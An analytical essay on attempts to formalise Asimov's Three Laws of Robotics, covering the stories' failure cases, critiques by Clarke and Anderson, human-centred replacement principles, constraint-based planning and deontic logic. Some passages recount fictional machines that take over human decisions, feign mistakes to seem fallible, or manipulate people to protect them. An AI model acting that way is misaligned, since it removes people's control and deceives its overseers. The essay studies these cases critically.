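# Formalising Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics: attempts at a precise definition of robot safety

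## What are the Three Laws, and what must a precise version settle?

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised for the robots in his stories. In order of priority, they require a robot not to injure people or let them come to harm, to obey people, and to protect itself. Asimov used them to generate plots, but engineers took an interest early. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to Asimov's fiction, according to the information-technology consultant Roger Clarke in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993).

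Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to turn the laws into a safety criterion, a condition precise enough to decide whether a given robot's behaviour in a given situation is safe. Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, made an early attempt in *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms". They argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

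### The wording and the ranking

The First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared in "Runaround" in March 1942, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. Asimov credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating the laws in a conversation in December 1940, but Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's stories.

Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942) sets out the three laws. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" or, through inaction, let one "come to harm". The Second Law requires it to follow human orders "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law". The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov counted 61 words in the laws. In a remark that Clarke quotes, he was glad of their ambiguity because it kept supplying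 him with new stories, but such ambiguity is a drawback in a specification.

The First Law makes two different kinds of demand. *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), from the human-robot interaction programme HRI Podcast, separates them as action and inaction. "May not injure" prohibits only harm that the robot itself does, so a robot that never moves will rarely break it. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) makes the same point about industrial safety standards, which an engineer could satisfy trivially by keeping the robot switched off.

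The rest of the law, the inaction clause, is a duty to rescue. It covers harm that the robot had no part in causing, so standing still can be a breach. The duty has no obvious boundary, because the text does not specify how near a danger must be or how hard the robot must look for it. Weld and Etzioni judged that formalising this clause for an agent without complete information was "fraught with difficulties". They worried that the agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time sensing for dangers it might be able to prevent. They sketched an extension to cover the clause but did not develop it further. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), some robots lack the clause, with bad results.

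Under the Second Law, any human being can give a robot valid orders, and no person's orders outrank another's. One of Asimov's own characters asks whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal or a well-meaning person who does not know what the order will lead to. The robot must also tell an order from a casual request. On Clarke's reading, the exception for the First Law stops a robot from continuing a programmed task once it would injure someone, and stops people from using the robot as an accomplice in an assault or a suicide. The Third Law adds a weak survival instinct. A robot may not injure a person in self-defence, and it apparently has to dismantle itself if ordered to.

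The phrases "except where" and "as long as" create a priority ordering, in which a lower rule counts only among the actions that the higher rules leave open. A program could apply such an ordering as a series of filters:

1. Begin with the set A of everything the robot could do next.
2. Keep the subset A₁ of actions that comply with the First Law.
3. Within A₁, keep the subset A₂ of actions that carry out the robot's orders. If there are none, the robot drops the order and A₂ = A₁.
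4. Within A₂, keep the subset A₃ of actions that preserve the robot. If there are none, A₃ = A₂.

The robot may then do anything in A₃. No benefit under a lower law justifies breaching a higher one, so the robot must not injure a human to obey an order, however urgent, or disobey an order to preserve itself, however expensive it is.

In *Runaround*, Powell explains that each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, whose strength depends on how the robot was built and how firmly an order was phrased. A strengthened Third Law can therefore balance a casually worded order, and this has left the robot on Mercury in a stalemate. A strict priority ordering would prevent this because it compares the laws' ranks and ignores their strengths. Only the First Law behaves like a strictly higher rank in the story. When Powell walks into lethal sunlight, an old robot comes to fetch him even though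 he orders it to stop. Weld and Etzioni use strict ranks throughout, so safety constraints override human orders, and human orders override the agent's standing instruction to tidy up after itself.

Asimov later placed a Zeroth Law above the three to protect humanity as a whole. He hinted at it in a 1950 story and stated it in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). Clarke, quoting the novel, has "may not injure humanity", while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has "may not harm humanity". Both versions include an inaction clause. In the revised set that Clarke prints, the First Law gains its own exception, "unless this would violate the Zeroth Law of Robotics". The Zeroth Law therefore adds a filter before A₁, and an action that kills one person can pass that filter, or can even be the only action that does.

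In Asimov's novel, a roboticist objects to the Zeroth Law because one can point to an injured person but not to an injury to humanity. One of the robots adds that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, whereas the Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities. Clarke points out that this overstates the difference, since harm to individuals involves probabilities too. Weld and Etzioni quote only the three laws of 1942.

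### What the wording leaves open

Weld and Etzioni open with four questions for a designer: how to formalise harm, how to avoid harmful actions without an impossible amount of computation, what to do when the agent's goals conflict with avoiding harm, and when to stop a person from harming herself. To answer them, the designer must specify six things that the laws leave open: who counts as human, what counts as harm, what the outcome is compared with, what period is considered, how probable the harm must be, and what to do when every action harms someone.

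"Human being" is harder to define than it looks. In Asimov's fiction, a robot's makers supply its definition, and Clarke lists skin colour, height and accent among the features they might use. A narrow definition denies whole groups of people the law's protection without changing the law's wording. The robots in one late novel settle on all members of the species *Homo sapiens*, which is sensible, but no camera can check species membership directly. A real robot has only sensor readings, some of them doubtful, and a usable criterion must also cover unidentified shapes and areas the robot cannot see. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) avoids the need for recognition by treating every unseen point as a possible moving object, human or otherwise.

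Harm can be defined broadly or narrowly. Zanella and colleagues ask whether safety means preventing only physical injury or also pain and discomfort. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses quantities that engineers can measure, such as force, speed and transferred energy. Asimov's stories extend harm to hurt feelings. Weld and Etzioni extend it to property and to hazards left behind. In one of their examples, a program frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. In another, a robot repairs a pothole and leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Under the First Law, a robot may not "injure" people or let them "come to harm", and the second phrase is arguably wider. Anyone formalising the law must decide whether the duty to rescue covers more kinds of misfortune than the prohibition does.

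A definition of harm also needs a baseline to compare outcomes with. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. She is worse off than she was a moment earlier, but far better off than if Robbie had stood still. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a paper on software agents that learn to avoid needless damage, calls the first baseline the starting state and the second the inaction baseline. Neither fits the First Law well. The starting state makes Robbie's rescue look like an injury, while under the inaction baseline a robot that stands by can never count as having harmed anyone, even though the First Law requires it to rescue people.

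The tractor case is over in seconds, but many cases take longer. The pothole robot injures nobody while it works, and the injury happens later, when a driver hits the oil. The robot would count as safe under a criterion that covers only its next movement. But Bouraine and colleagues point out that guaranteeing that a robot will never collide with anything requires complete knowledge of the future, in some situations without any time limit. Looking further ahead can also change whether an action counts as harmful. One of Asimov's robots learns, after generations of self-development, that what seems cruel to a person may turn out to be kind in the long run. Somebody has to choose how far ahead to look, and a robot that can justify present harm by distant benefit has a great deal of latitude.

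A precise version must also settle how much risk a robot may take. The First Law is worded as an absolute ban, yet almost anything a robot does near people carries some risk, and Clarke concludes that a useful robot must judge how much to tolerate. It must also weigh a likely minor harm to one person against an unlikely grave harm to another, a trade-off on which he finds the stories inconsistent. Zanella and colleagues describe ISO's approach as keeping a robot within limits that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Applied to Asimov's law, this approach replaces the absolute ban with a threshold. If the threshold is near zero, the prohibition on causing harm forbids the robot to move at all, while the inaction clause requires it to intervene in every small risk that anyone runs.

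Finally, the set A₁ may be empty. If two people are in equal danger and the robot can reach only one, every choice, including inaction, allows someone to come to harm. The 1942 laws do not cover this case. Clarke collects three rules for it from Asimov's later fiction. A robot should go by the number of people saved, should in general treat harm through action as worse than harm through inaction, and should choose at random between exactly equal harms. These rules can conflict when a robot must injure one person to save two, because the first favours acting and the second favours inaction.

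### Three uses of "passive"

"Passivity" in Asimov's sense means standing by. Work on robot safety also uses the word in technical senses, and no single passivity-based definition of safety is standard, so writers have to say which one they mean.

- Energy passivity is the control-theory property that a system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received; *Robust Semi-passive Velocity Field Control with Boundedness Guarantees for Safe Interaction* (2026) describes such a system as dissipating energy from outside without generating any internally.
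- Passive motion safety, the property that Bouraine and colleagues set out to guarantee, means that if a collision happens, the moving robot will already be at rest.
- Doing nothing as a baseline is a standard of comparison, the imagined course of events in which the agent takes no action, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) identifies it as a common reference point in research on side effects.

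A robot can have either energy passivity or passive motion safety without the other. A heavy trolley coasting with its motor off generates no energy, but it can still roll into someone. A motorised trolley that always brakes in time has passive motion safety, even though its motor supplies energy whenever it drives. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the shorter label "passive safety" for a robot that can come to a full stop before contact. That label is easy to confuse with energy passivity.

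A baseline of "doing nothing" is ambiguous when the robot is already moving. It could mean cutting the power, applying the brakes or holding the last command, and these can have different outcomes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), which examines penalties for changing the world, warns that inaction baselines do not always represent safe policies.

Engineers also call a machine fail-passive if it becomes harmless when its power is cut. A fixed industrial arm can meet that description, but *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a walking humanoid cannot, because it falls over without power.

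### A robot, a tray and an open stairwell

The laws and the passive kinds of safety both apply in the following example. A robot with 20 kg of moving mass is carrying a tray at 1 m/s, under orders to deliver it. Nearby, a person is walking at 1.2 m/s towards an open stairwell 3 m away. The person will reach the edge in 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5 seconds, during which the robot would travel 2.5 m.

The robot can continue its delivery, stop where it is, or leave its route to block the person's path and risk a collision. Nobody has given it an order about the person, and it cannot tell whether the person has seen the drop.

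## How do the laws fail as they are written?

Asimov's stories contain most of the known objections to the laws. In the HRI Podcast episode, Christoph Bartneck points out that Asimov worked out the limits of the laws himself. Scholars later added objections that do not depend on fiction, including that a robot is the wrong thing to give rules to.

### Failures in the stories

The deadlock in "Runaround" comes from an order to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to the robot. The order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength k. The Third Law pushes it away with a strength p(r), which grows as the distance r to the pool shrinks. Where p(r) = k, the robot has no reason to go nearer or to retreat, so it keeps running round the pool in a circle at that distance. According to Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines*, a short critique of the laws,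 the deadlock ends when the humans put their own lives at risk, which brings in the First Law.

If the laws are strictly ranked, a careless remark would send the robot into danger. Ranking also cannot resolve contradictory orders of equal force from two people. Clarke adds that time can cause a deadlock. A robot that pauses to gather more data may find a better rescue or discover someone in greater danger, but the person in front of it may die in the meantime. Asimov apparently never explored whether the laws still govern a robot that has been ordered to wait. If they do not, an attacker could disable a robot guard by giving it that order.

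The robot in "Liar!" can read minds and counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. Eventually both speaking and keeping quiet would hurt someone, and the robot breaks down. Limiting "harm" to bodily injury would free it to tell the truth, but also to terrorise people without injuring them. In one of Asimov's later novels, the compromise is that a robot prefers the truth if lying would do roughly equal harm. The robot must then measure the harm each would do.

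"Little Lost Robot" is about removing the inaction clause. People at a research station work for short periods in gamma radiation that does them little harm, but the robots keep "rescuing" them, and the radiation destroys the robots. The officials therefore obtain robots that may not injure people but need not protect them. This opens a loophole:

1. The robot holds a heavy weight above a person. It knows that it is fast and strong enough to catch the weight, so letting go will not injure anyone.
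2. The robot lets go.
3. Gravity is now doing the work. Failing to catch the weight is inaction, which the shortened law permits.

The person dies even though each step complies with the law. The full First Law would require the catch, but it would also bring back the unwanted rescues. A narrower repair would be to judge the robot's whole course of action, so that letting go and then failing to catch counts as one injury.

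In "The Evitable Conflict", machines that must protect people end up ruling them. The machines manage the world's economy and make deliberate mistakes so that people will keep believing that the machines are fallible and that humans still have a role. Ruling people in this way doesn't break the First Law. If a machine forecasts better than people do, leaving a decision to them allows some harm that the machine could have prevented, which the inaction clause forbids. An order to hand back control falls under the Second Law, so the First Law overrides it. A more capable machine makes the problem worse, because it foresees more harm and has more grounds for overruling people.

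The Zeroth Law extends this reasoning to humanity as a whole. In Asimov's novels of the 1980s, a telepathic robot manipulates people to solve their problems. As Clarke reads the laws, they would allow the robot to make people forget its powers if the knowledge would harm them. The robots conclude that choosing between humans is not enough and that they "must be able to shape" them. Humanity becomes peaceful and stagnant. Jack Williamson had taken the idea further in "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots instructed to guard people from harm forbid them to do anything risky.

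A robot can also do harm without knowing it. In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, a detective supposes that one robot poisoned an arrow and another handed it to a boy, neither knowing about the poison. He complains that roboticists state the First Law without the words "to its knowledge", although it forbids only harm that a robot knows it would do. A criminal can therefore divide a murder into tasks that each look harmless. Ignorance can also cause harm that nobody intends, as in Clarke's example of a robot with no first-aid training that moves an accident victim and breaks the person's spinal cord.

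### Clarke's review of the laws as a design

Clarke treated the stories as a thought experiment for information technologists. He asked whether a set of rules could reliably control partly autonomous machines in the real world. He found that the published laws do not fully explain how Asimov's robots behave, because the stories take further rules for granted. His extended set has seven laws, among them:

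- a Meta-Law, under which a robot may not act at all unless the laws govern its actions;
- a law requiring a robot to carry out the duties in its programming unless a higher law forbids it;
- a Procreation Law, under which a robot may not help to design or build another robot that the laws do not govern.

He also wanted rules for robots that supervise other robots. A subordinate robot would have to obey its supervisor and, if necessary, sacrifice itself to protect it.

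The Meta-Law requires a component that detects when the laws have stopped working and reports the fault or immobilises the robot. That component can also fail, and so can anything that monitors it. Clarke concluded that a robot's good behaviour always depends on outside design and maintenance. He called for checks on the laws and further checks on those checks.

Clarke found two other obstacles. A machine's owner normally expects to be its main beneficiary, but any passer-by could countermand a company's instructions to a robot that followed the laws. Values also change, and programmers may find old ones hard to replace if their effects are scattered throughout a system. Clarke adds that the Third Law would make old robots resist destruction, but this point is weaker because the Second Law would make them obey an order to submit.

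Clarke concluded that the stories disprove the idea they started from and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories cannot support so broad a claim. Asimov needed plots, so he chose situations in which the laws go wrong. The stories show that these laws can fail, but not how often, and they do not test other rules. The argument about monitoring is better because it does not rely on fiction. It shows that people must inspect and maintain robots, as they must aircraft. Clarke also suggested a more modest use for the laws, as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain robots.

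### Anderson's argument from the treatment of robots

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson objects to what the laws do to the robot. Her main example is Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", about Andrew, a robot who wins his legal freedom and wants people to accept him as human. While he is on his way to the library, bullies order him to undress and then take himself apart. The laws require him to obey and forbid him to fight back, and only the arrival of a human friend saves him.

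Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A robot either has moral standing, meaning that its interests count in deciding what is right, or it does not.
2. If it has moral standing, forcing it to be a slave is wrong, and the laws force it to be one.
3. If it has no moral standing, people who mistreat a humanlike robot are still more likely to go on to mistreat other people.
4. The laws allow people to mistreat robots.
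5. Whatever the robot's status, the laws are therefore an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. To support the second step, Anderson applies several philosophers' tests for moral standing to Andrew. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer ask whether a being can suffer, Immanuel Kant asks whether it is conscious of itself, and Michael Tooley asks whether it can desire the thing it would have a right to. Tibor Machan requires it to be a moral agent, and Mary Anne Warren combines these tests with others, including whether it has emotions. Anderson finds that Andrew passes most, if not all, of the tests.

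However, Andrew passes because Asimov wrote him that way. Anderson accepts that a sceptic could attribute any behaviour of a real robot, including talk of freedom, to its programming. The second step therefore counts against the laws only for robots like Andrew, and nobody has shown that any real robot is like him.

The third step comes from Kant, who held that animals have no moral standing but that cruelty to them hardens people towards one another. This is a claim about human psychology, and Anderson's evidence for it is a scene in which the bullies turn from Andrew and insult his rescuer. Researchers could test it by comparing how people treat one another after abusing a humanlike robot, an ordinary machine, or neither. Anderson says the argument grows stronger the more closely a robot resembles a human. The argument therefore has little force against putting the laws into a delivery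 trolley, so her conclusion that the laws fail "whatever the status" of the machine is too broad.

Anderson herself qualifies the fourth step in a note to the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), where she concedes that the laws strictly give humans no permissions or obligations. She replies that, without further principles, people will naturally read the laws as permissive. But such principles would be simple to add. A ban on abusing robots, or a limit on who may give them orders, would have stopped the bullies without changing the First Law. Allowing Andrew to defend himself by force would change the First Law and make him less safe for people nearby, so to that extent treating the robot better conflicts with keeping people safe.

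As an alternative, Anderson favours the approach of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed several duties with no fixed ranking, each of which holds unless a stronger one conflicts with it. A program might learn how to settle conflicts by generalising from people's judgements of particular cases. She would begin with programs that only advise people, such as MedEthEx, which she and two colleagues built for health-care workers. An adviser can leave hard decisions to its user, although the robot near the open stairwell has little time to consult anyone. The designers of an adviser also need not decide whether it has moral standing.

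### Rules for people instead of robots

In 2009, the American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods argued that the First Law's biggest fault is that it makes the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods also doubted that robots could reliably recognise people or follow open-ended conversation, although language models have since weakened the point about conversation.

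They proposed three replacement laws:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and that this is consistent with the first two laws.

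Under their first law, Murphy and Woods wanted safety plans, checklists and recorders like an aircraft's black box, and they thought a robot should stop or return home if it lost its signal. They complained that some researchers preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission. In 1995, for example, a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive a robot car from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permits, and the authorities stopped the car in Kansas.

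Under their second law, a robot could ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeded their authority to get a superior's confirmation. This would cover Andrew's bullies, who had no authority to give him orders. Their third law reflects automation research that found that abrupt transfers of control between machines and people contribute to failures. It also lets a machine keep control briefly when a person could not react in time.

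A robot could not apply the first of these laws by itself. "The highest standards" refers to documents written by other people, so the law is only as precise as those documents. The law does, however, make someone answerable for meeting the standards.

A British group took the same approach further. In 2010, experts working with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds scientific research, drafted five principles of robotics. One of them, the technology lawyer Lilian Edwards (2010), published an early version as "Three Laws for Roboticists", which she offered as a way to start a discussion. The principles went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published them in a journal. In the wording of Winfield, in *draft ethical principles of robotics*, they amount to the following:

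1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. As far as practicable, they should design and operate robots to comply with existing laws and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
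4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it plain that a robot is a machine.
5. Every robot should have an identifiable person who is legally responsible for it.

Alan Winfield (2011), a roboticist in the group that wrote the EPSRC principles of robotics, described them as precepts for the people who research, design, make, supply and maintain robots. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) presents the first three as corrections of Asimov's laws, on the ground that robots are not responsible parties. The academics in the group also worried about how readily people identify with robots. A company or government could exploit this by presenting a robot as the responsible party.

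The principles are weaker than the First Law because they allow an exception for national security and contain no duty to rescue anyone. If the person falls down the stairwell, the fifth principle helps a court to find whoever is answerable for the robot. But none of the five specifies what the robot should do before the fall, while it is still carrying its tray, whether that is to continue, stop or block the person's way.

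Murphy, Woods and the British group have the better case on responsibility, because a robot cannot pay compensation or take part in an inquiry as a person can. But a robot still needs a safety criterion under their rules. A designer with a duty to make it safe must program it to choose between actions, and so must decide what counts as harm and how much risk to allow. Anderson calls it computer ethics when a designer builds limits into a machine, and reserves "machine ethics" for a machine that applies principles to new dilemmas itself. People can still bear responsibility for what a machine of the second kind does.

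### Is the wording at fault, or the principle?

A defender of the laws can admit all the failures in the stories and blame the wording. Robohub's article rejects the laws as an adequate basis for ethics but accepts that they are organised around preventing harm to people. Asimov argued in 1981 that the laws already apply to every tool, which must be safe to use, do its job and stay intact while doing it. Few people would dispute those aims, so on this view engineers should keep them and either rewrite the vague wording, as a 2025 preprint attempts to do, or use a measurable quantity such as empowerment. Empowerment reflects how much an agent can influence what it later perceives.

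Better wording would fix several of the failures. A rule for breaking ties would end the circling in "Runaround", and an explicit definition of harm would settle whether the robot in "Liar!" may flatter people. Applying the law to whole courses of action would close the loophole in "Little Lost Robot".

The takeover in "The Evitable Conflict" is harder to fix. Let h(a) be the probability that someone comes to harm if the robot takes action a, and suppose that a precise First Law requires the smallest possible h(a). Usually one action will have the lowest value, perhaps by a tiny margin. The robot must take that action whatever its orders, so the Second Law hardly ever affects what it does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), noting that there is always some way to reduce the probability of harm a little further. A law could instead permit every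 action with h(a) ≤ ε, where ε is a fixed limit, so that orders could determine which of these actions the robot takes. But choosing ε is a question of principle, because it means deciding how much protection people should give up in return for control.

If two people are in mortal danger and the robot can reach only one, it cannot satisfy the inaction clause. Redefining the other terms does not solve this problem either, as long as death counts as harm. The robot therefore cannot always meet an absolute duty to prevent all harm, although it may be able to meet a duty to prevent as much as possible.

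A trial could help settle whether the laws fail because of their wording or their principles. One group would write the definitions, a second would independently choose the test situations, and a panel would judge what the robot did. If the robot broke its written rules, that would be an engineering fault and would count against neither view. The useful cases would be those where the robot followed the rules and the panel still condemned the result. If amendments corrected these cases without causing failures in earlier ones, and new failures became rarer, the wording was at fault. If each amendment caused new failures elsewhere, or failures increased as the robot got better at forecasting, the principles would be at fault. The panel's disagreements would also be evidence, because no wording can produce the right answer where well-informed people cannot agree on what it is.

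## Can the laws be written as rules that a program checks?

Weld and Etzioni wrote part of the First Law as constraints on a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. Many of their examples concern "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a computer, but the method would be the same for a robot. They answered three of their four questions and sketched an answer to the last:

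1. Formalising harm: the designer lists conditions that the agent must not disturb, and others that it must restore before it finishes.
2. Limiting the computation: the agent checks each action against the list before adding it to a plan.
3. Conflicts with the agent's goals: what the agent must not disturb outranks the goal, and the goal outranks what it must restore.
4. Stopping a person from harming herself: they suggested extending the constraints to other people's actions, but saw serious problems with the idea.

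They kept the constraints simple because the alternatives required more computation or more engineering work. If the agent scored every state of the world with a number, it would have to find the best plan, which in the worst case would mean examining every possible plan. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would be intractable. Engineers could build safe reflexes into an agent by hand, but they would have to redo the work for each new goal and for each user with a different idea of harm.

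The planner relies on the assumptions that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that each action is a single indivisible step with fully predictable effects.

### Constraints on what a plan may change

A "dont-disturb" constraint protects a condition C. Let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if the following holds for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables in C:

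if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ.

Weld and Etzioni's example protects files that have no backup (∨ means "or"):

dont-disturb( written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )

Every file that is on tape or disk at the start must remain in at least one of those places. The agent may therefore delete a file once a copy is on tape.

The baseline is the starting state, so the agent must not create new violations but need not repair old ones. If the constraint protects the privacy of someone's files and one of them is already public, the agent can leave it public. This also means no two constraints can conflict, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them.

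One of the paper's examples does not fit this definition. Weld and Etzioni write that dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", forbids any change to P. But P ∧ ¬P is a contradiction, so it is never true in W₀, and under the definition the constraint forbids nothing. To forbid any change to P, a designer needs two constraints, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P).

The planner applies the constraints while it builds a plan. Suppose a user asks it to bring disk use below 90%, and the disk holds a paper, paper.tex, with no copy on tape.

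1. The planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes the file. Its effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file).
2. It works out when this effect would break the constraint. The answer is ¬written-to-tape(paper.tex), meaning that deletion does damage if the file is not on tape. If there were no such condition, the planner would add the command at once.
3. It tries to "disavow" the effect, which it may do if the effect was already true at the start. The file existed at the start, so this fails.
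4. It tries to "confront" the effect. This works for an action that does damage only in certain circumstances, which the planner can rule out in advance. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
5. It can "evade" the damage by making sure that the file is on tape, which means adding a step to archive it before the deletion.
6. Otherwise it must "refuse" the command and look for another way to free space. If it finds none, it turns down the user's request.

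Each check is fast, and its running time grows in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of effects the action has and c is the length of the constraint. The running time of the whole search is harder to predict, because ruling out actions can shorten the search, lengthen it or stop it from ever finishing.

The disavow step, as stated in the paper, has a loophole. Suppose the user wants free disk space and a blank tape. The planner could archive paper.tex to the tape, delete it from the disk and then erase the tape. Erasing the tape makes "paper.tex is not on tape" true, but that was already true at the start, so the planner may disavow the effect. The file is now gone from both places, which the definition forbids. The planner should disavow an effect only if the protected condition was already false at the start.

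A "restore" constraint is weaker because it allows the agent to disturb a condition as long as the condition is true again at the end or the goal requires it to be false. An agent that decompresses old mail to search it should compress it again afterwards. The planner first finds a way to reach the goal, then adds steps to clean up, and abandons any clean-up that proves impossible. It can therefore leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in practice, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible. Injuries are often irreversible, so a designer would have to protect people with dont-disturb.

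### The inaction clause and the planner

Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves. A computer that asks whether the user really wants to delete all her files is vigilant in a primitive way. They suggested adding the name of an agent to each constraint. A constraint with "self" would cover only the program's own actions. With "Sam", the program would also clean up after Sam and try to stop him from breaking the constraint, and with "everyone", it would do the same for all agents.

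They had two reasons to doubt the suggestion besides their worry about an endless search for dangers. The program has no information about Sam's goals, so it might undo his work or tidy up before he has finished. Users would also probably find vigilance extremely annoying. They left open how to limit the use of resources that a goal legitimately consumes, such as the eggs in an omelette, and how to trade one harm against another without heavy computation.

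Assuming that only the agent changes the world also means that the inaction clause never applies, because nobody can then come to harm unless the agent acts. The planner would treat the person near the open stairwell as if she were standing still.

If a designer dropped this assumption and included other people's movements in Wⱼ, the constraint dont-disturb(¬fallen(person)) would rule out every plan during which the person falls, including a plan to wait, so the prohibition would become a duty to rescue. But if two people were about to fall and the robot could reach only one, their constraints would conflict, because no plan could satisfy both.

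Later research on planning has addressed parts of the problem. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2022) studies conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. Its program learns during its search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so it can turn back earlier. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) considers a world with several independent agents and defines harmful side effects by how they affect the other agents' ability to act. This is relevant to Weld and Etzioni's worry that their agent knew nothing about other people's goals.

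### Whose duty is it?

Weld and Etzioni's constraints describe states of the world and contain no word for "must". Deontic logic, which supplies one, is the branch of logic that deals with notions such as obligation, permission and prohibition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontic Logic*, 2006).

In the standard version, ○P means "it ought to be the case that P". Three of its principles matter here:

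- If P is provable, then ○P.
- If ○(P → Q) and ○P, then ○Q. The arrow means "if … then".
- If ○P, then not ○¬P. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Let F mean that the person falls down the stairwell. The formula ○¬F states that she ought not to fall, but it does not specify who has to prevent it. The duty could belong to the robot, to the person herself or to whoever left the stairwell open. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello make this objection in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), pointing out that standard deontic logic has neither agents nor actions, and that Asimov's laws plainly refer to both.

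They turned to a logic by the philosopher John Horty, which has two further operators. Sees(r, P) means that agent r sees to it that P, and Ought(r, P) means that r ought to see to it that P. These can express the two halves of the First Law separately, for a robot r and a human h:

- The prohibition on injury is Ought(r, ¬Sees(r, injured(h))). The robot must not be the one that brings the injury about.
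- The duty to rescue is Ought(r, ¬injured(h)). The robot must make sure that the injury does not happen, whatever its cause.

If the robot continues its delivery and the person falls, it has broken the second rule but arguably not the first, because she walked there herself.

Bringsjord and colleagues reject the standard logic's "it ought to be that the robot sees to it that P" as a substitute for "the robot ought to see to it that P", and Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, argues that the two are not equivalent. The stairwell example shows how they could differ. Suppose that in the best possible course of events the robot steps into the person's path and she stops in time. Then it ought to be that the robot steps into her path. But if she might not stop, this could knock her over the edge, and it no longer follows that the robot ought to do it, because the robot controls only its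 own movement and not her reaction.

Bringsjord and colleagues demonstrated the method on an imaginary hospital with two robots. The first looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. The human overseers can choose between four ethical codes:

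- J requires the first robot to switch off the life support.
- J* adds to J that the second robot must delay the painkiller.
- O requires the second robot not to delay the painkiller.
- O* adds to O that the first robot must not switch off the life support.

The overseers also rank the four possible outcomes, and the best is that neither patient suffers. The program then tries to prove, for each code, that adopting it leads to the best outcome, and succeeds only for O*. Code O fails because it places no duty on the first robot. The proof assumes that the robots meet their obligations, at least the stringent ones.

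The example is easy because people have already labelled every action and outcome. The program never has to work out whether something harms a patient, which is the hard part of applying the First Law.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, solved the same example in standard deontic logic. They put the robot's name inside the action, as in ○act(robot 1, switch off), and cited earlier work for the view that the two logics are not essentially different. Their theorem prover took 2.6 seconds to show that O* guarantees the best outcome, and they too found that no other code does. So a designer can record which robot has a duty without a special operator, at least when each robot has one simple choice and chance plays no part. Their result differs slightly from that of Bringsjord and colleagues, because they prove that the best outcome holds in every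 world where all the duties are met, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues also assume that the robots actually do their duty.

### Contradictions, exceptions and repairs

Bringsjord and colleagues did not formalise the Three Laws. In a note, they explain that this would take a more expressive logic than the one they used, and they sketch a formula for the First Law alone. With the operator written as "Ought", it is:

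∀x ∀y ∀p ( (Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → Ought(x, ¬p)) )

The First Law can be written as a formula: for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p would injure y, then x ought to see to it that p does not happen. This makes every robot responsible for preventing every injury to everyone, with no exception for injuries a robot cannot prevent. The formula also does not define "injure".

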